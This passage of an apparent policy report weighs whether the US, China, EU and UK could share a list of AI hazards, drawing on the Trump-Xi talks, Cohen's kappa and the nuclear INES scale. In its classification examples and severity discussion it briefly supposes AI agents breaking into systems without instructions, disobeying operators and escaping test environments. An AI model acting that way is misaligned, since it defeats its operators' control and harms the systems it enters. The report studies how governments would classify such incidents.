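Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. In its account of the talks, China promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations. Neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

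Bessent described the main AI result on television the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, which The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said more narrowly that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone's choice of target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign.

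The promise goes beyond nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer than the Lima understanding. According to VOA, neither government included the promise in a written statement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither has explained how it would work. The Chinese report of the meeting is broader and does not mention the military. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi urged both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

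"Involved" is also a low standard. People were involved throughout the merchant ship episode, and they had still started preparing to board because of a chatbot's mistake.

Reports from Shenzhen describe the leaders' meeting but not a separate session of the dialogue that both governments had scheduled for November. They also do not mention any agreed category of incident, so the channel still has no public rule for when to use it. The chip dispute and the action plan remain open. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

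## Could one list of hazards serve all four governments?

One full list would probably fail because the four governments disagree about whether some of its entries are harms. A short list of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control could work if the governments also agreed on how to classify an incident that fits two entries.

### Four ways to share a list

The most ambitious design is a single list of every hazard that any of the four governments names. Zeng and colleagues built something like it in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*. They put subverting state authority, which they found mainly in Chinese texts, in the same broad group as discouraging people from voting, which is closer to American and European concerns. They also wrote that China's enforcement of some of these entries amounts to censorship. Researchers can list a rule without committing to it, but a government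 that signed the list would seem to endorse all of it.

A long list can also distort priorities. Privacy and discrimination make up 132 of the 314 risks, or 42%, because the researchers combined each kind of violation with each kind of personal data or protected characteristic. An official who counted entries would overestimate how much governments worry about these two areas.

In a shorter design, the four governments would together define a common core of a few hazards, and each would list its other concerns in its own annex. The red lines that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in 2024 come close to such a core, and Liu Chong's common language for AI risks would need one.

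Under a crosswalk, each government keeps its own list, and a shared table matches their entries. The World Internet Conference recommends something similar, making incident classifications work together while different systems coexist. No government would have to change its laws, but officials would have to update the table constantly because the lists keep changing.

The last design is a severity scale, which rates how bad an incident was without assigning it a category. Two governments could disagree about whether the break-in at Hugging Face was a cyberattack or a loss of control and still give it the same score.

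Each design would require all four governments to give something up:

| Design | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full list | Its 2025 decision to drop discrimination, and its view of export controls as legitimate policy | Its refusal to treat censorship as a harm | Its view of political speech as a right | Its narrow focus on security |
| Core with annexes | Sole control over what counts as a dangerous model | Political content as a shared priority, and tests that look only at a model's answers | Equal status for discrimination and manipulation | Equal status for fraud and child abuse imagery |
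| Crosswalk | Some secrecy about the NSA's benchmark | Freedom to file one incident under several entries | Developers' freedom to choose between categories | The convenience of having no official definitions of unacceptable harm |
| Severity scale | Control over news of its companies' failures | Confidentiality of companies' incident reports | Separate treatment of rights, which are hard to score beside deaths | Discretion over incidents in AISI's own tests |

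The crosswalk requires the least work and achieves the least, because matching two entries doesn't make their definitions the same. The core requires more of each government but would let an official in London know what a colleague in Beijing meant by a term.

### Political content and rights

If four governments signed a list that included inciting subversion, China's regulators could cite it as international approval of their censorship. Chinese officials could reasonably reply that a list leaving out most of their filing test would misdescribe how governments regulate AI, since their filing system is the only one of the four with a fixed pass mark. They could add that other governments judge content too, since the EU bans AI-generated intimate images made without consent and CAISI scores chatbots for Chinese Communist Party narratives.

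This answer justifies describing the Chinese entries in an annex, but putting them in the core would have practical consequences. If the four governments promised to help each other trace the people behind any core incident, Beijing could ask London to identify someone who had used a chatbot to write a satire of the party. The annexes would therefore need an explicit rule that no government has to test for, report or investigate entries in another's annex.

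The EU would have the opposite complaint, because a core of three security hazards would make discrimination look optional. Discrimination came to look similarly optional when the drafters of the EU's Code took it off the list of specified risks. Companies would probably build tests for the shared core first and for the annexes later, if at all.

Supporters of a short core could reply that EU law would still apply, including the AI Act's fines, but companies could still neglect the annexes. A common incident form would help more. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) draws on an MIT tracker that rates about 1,500 incidents from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, including privacy, civil rights and differential treatment as well as physical and financial damage. On such a form, a ransomware attack that exposed patients' HIV records would count as cyber offence and also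 receive a score for privacy.

The core would still leave out the biased hiring tool, a hazard the EU would want on the list. China also tests for discrimination but defines it differently, and the current US administration would probably refuse to include it.

### Manipulation and export controls

"Harmful manipulation" would be the hardest of the EU Code's specified risks to share. A British official might think of fraud, an American one of Chinese propaganda, and a Chinese one of a foreign-backed campaign against the party, a label that could include ordinary dissent. Each government could claim that the others supported its own interpretation.

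The best reply is to define manipulation by its method and ignore the message. The World Internet Conference describes two useful cases. The FBI has recorded criminals using AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials and get access to accounts or money. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video falsely showed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. Both cases use a convincing imitation of a real person to deceive, which officials can check without judging anybody's politics.

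A broader test, such as whether the speaker hid their identity, would endanger dissidents, who often post anonymously for their own safety. The core list could therefore safely cover deceptive impersonation but nothing broader. It would leave out the large-scale persuasion that the EU's Code covers and AISI studies, even when a chatbot openly says it is one.

China's entry on export controls raises another problem. Washington would object that Beijing had listed a trade dispute as an AI risk and that Beijing could quote the shared list against American chip policy. Beijing could respond by proposing a neutral entry for the "sudden loss of an essential AI service", which would cover losses caused by a factory fire, a supplier's bankruptcy or a government ban. That entry would also apply if China restricted exports of its own advanced models.

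American officials would probably still refuse the entry, since their own bans would be the most obvious example of it. It fits better in China's annex. If a ban did disable a hospital, the incident form could record the injuries without a ruling on whether the ban was justified.

### One hundred incidents, two sets of statistics

Even the short core would fail if governments drew its boundaries differently. The following example is invented. Governments A and B each sort the same 100 incidents into cyber offence and loss of control. A counts 60 as cyber offence and 40 as loss of control, while B counts 30 and 70. They agree on 70 incidents. Only one table fits these numbers:

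| | B: cyber offence | B: loss of control | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cyber offence | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| A: loss of control | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total for B | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Agreement on 70% of cases sounds good, but two officials who assigned labels at random would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two people who sort the same items, corrects for this:

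kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose A and B assigned their labels at random but kept the same totals. Both would choose cyber offence in 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 of the cases and loss of control in 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so chance agreement is 0.46. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.24 / 0.54, or about 0.44. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so the two governments are less than halfway from chance to full agreement.

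Two governments can classify the same incidents differently without either making a mistake. Suppose that in 30 of 100 incidents a criminal used a model to break into a computer system, in 30 an AI agent broke in without instructions, and in 40 an agent disobeyed its operators without breaking into anything. Government A sorts by effect and counts every break-in as cyber offence, so it puts 60 incidents in that category and 40 in the other. Government B sorts by cause and counts a break-in as cyber offence only if a person directed it, so it puts 30 in that category and 70 in the other. They disagree only about the 30 incidents in which an agent broke in without instructions.

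A minister who compared the published totals might think that A had twice as many cyberattacks as B. The governments could adopt one rule, but then at least one of them would have to redo its statistics. Or both could record whether a person directed the incident and whether anyone or anything entered a system without permission. From those two facts, each could work out its own totals and the other's. A crosswalk needs this kind of information because a table that only matched "cyber offence" with "cyber offence" would hide the difference.

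Kappa is also useful for rare hazards, where simple agreement can be misleading. If A and B each found two cases of loss of control among 100 incidents, with no overlap, they would agree on 96% of the incidents. Their kappa would be slightly below zero, because they would not have agreed on any case of loss of control.

### What the nuclear scale can teach

Rival states already share a severity scale for nuclear accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought together the experts who developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) lists China, Russia, the UK and the US as participants, along with India, Pakistan and Iran.

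The scale has seven levels, and each is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. A single death from radiation is at level 4, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is at level 5 and Chernobyl is at level 7. Officials rate an event on harm to people and the environment, damage to a plant's barriers and controls, and failures of its layers of safety measures. The event's level is the highest of the three ratings. If safety measures fail without consequences, the event can't go above level 3.

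An AI scale could copy several of these rules. If an agent escaped its test environment and engineers stopped it before it did any damage, the event would still count as a failure of safeguards. Under INES guidance on radioactive shipments that cross borders, the country where the damage occurs is usually best placed to file the rating, but the country that sent the shipment should do it if only the packaging or paperwork failed. For AI, the victim's government could rate an actual attack and the developer's government could rate a near miss.

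Countries usually rate their own accidents on INES, and Fukushima exposed this as a weakness. While Japan still rated the 2011 accident at level 5, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* argued for level 6, citing the explosions, the radiation released and the countermeasures. A month after the accident began, Japan raised its provisional rating to 7 (Dalton 2011, *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*). Officials had by then combined three reactors into a single event. The new rating heightened international concern, according to *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (Merrifield 2011).

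In Britain, an inspector at the nuclear regulator is responsible for INES, according to ONR's *The Role of the UK International Nuclear & Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. AISI would be the natural body to do this job for AI, but it would have had to rate the incident in its own July tests.

Critics also find the scale coarse. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) compares INES ratings with another measure of accident size and finds that Fukushima would need a score of 10.6 to fit the pattern, but the scale stops at 7. It also finds that some level 3 events belong at level 2. American industry representatives told the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, that an exaggerated rating for a minor fault could damage public confidence, and they asked for measurable criteria.

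AI harms would be harder to measure on one scale than nuclear accidents. Nuclear officials can convert a large release of different radioactive materials into an equivalent amount of iodine-131, but no such unit exists for comparing a leaked medical record with a blackout. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that its severity ratings for self-driving vehicles depend on analysts' judgement, and recommends tested scales like those police use for road crashes.

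In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response by applying eight criteria to ten cases. Five cases qualified for international coordination, two qualified for an alert and three needed no response. The rules worked well for a state-backed cyberattack but badly for harms that accumulate. At the peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexual deepfakes an hour without the subjects' consent, yet the case scored 3 out of 5 in several categories and never reached 4. It qualified only when the researchers assessed the images as one pattern.

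INES excludes military uses and malicious acts. An AI scale with the same limits would leave out ransomware gangs, state hackers and terrorists who want help with a weapon. It would still cover accidents, including AI agents acting without instructions. That might be enough for the channel between the US and China, but it would not cover the whole core.

The IAEA also warns against using its scale to compare countries or to decide on an emergency response. INES is voluntary, and the IAEA's *The INES Scale* explains that comparisons could mislead because countries differ in which events they communicate. A rating describes what has already happened, so governments would need something else to trigger a warning.

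The core could do that job. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report any case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues apply the same idea to AI by escalating immediately when a model helps with a CBRN weapon, somebody steals a model's weights or a developer loses control. California's law mostly applies only after harm occurs. Even the theft of weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and a developer that detects the theft may never learn whether it did.

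### What a trial could test

The four governments could test a core list before signing anything. Each would give its own officials the same 100 case files, all based on public incidents so nobody would have to reveal secrets. Like Gomez and colleagues, the organisers could change one fact at a time. In one version of the hospital attack, a gang directs the model. In another, an agent acts by itself, and in a third, staff stop the intrusion before it does any damage.

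Officials would first sort the files under their own government's list and then under the shared definitions. They would also record the basic facts and give each incident a severity score. The organisers could calculate kappa for each of the six pairs of governments and see whether the shared definitions raised it. They would need many cases on both sides of each boundary, because kappa is unreliable when one category is rare.

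Two teams from each government should sort the files separately. Colleagues in the same ministry may disagree too, so the kappa between a government's two teams would show how much agreement is realistic. If the four governments, using the shared definitions, agreed with each other about as well as those teams did, the core would be good enough to use. Some Chinese officials should work from the English files and others from a translation, to separate disagreements about policy from confusion over words such as *anquan*.

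The files should include a few political cases, such as an accurate answer about an event that the Chinese Communist Party censors. If the governments disagreed only on those cases, that would support moving political content to an annex. If they also disagreed about ordinary break-ins, it would be too early to adopt even a core list of three hazards.

A second round could test when each team decides to notify the others as details of an AI incident arrive in stages. It could be modelled on Polaris II, a World Health Organization exercise in April 2026 in which countries practised sharing information and coordinating for a major disease outbreak. Under INES, countries are encouraged to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours if possible, and to correct the rating later. The teams could try the same deadline and report the details that the World Internet Conference suggests: what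 happened, which systems it involved, and the type and severity of the harm.

The exercise could not test whether officials would report incidents candidly, because they had no reason to hide an invented one. They might delay reporting a real incident that embarrassed their country's leading AI company.
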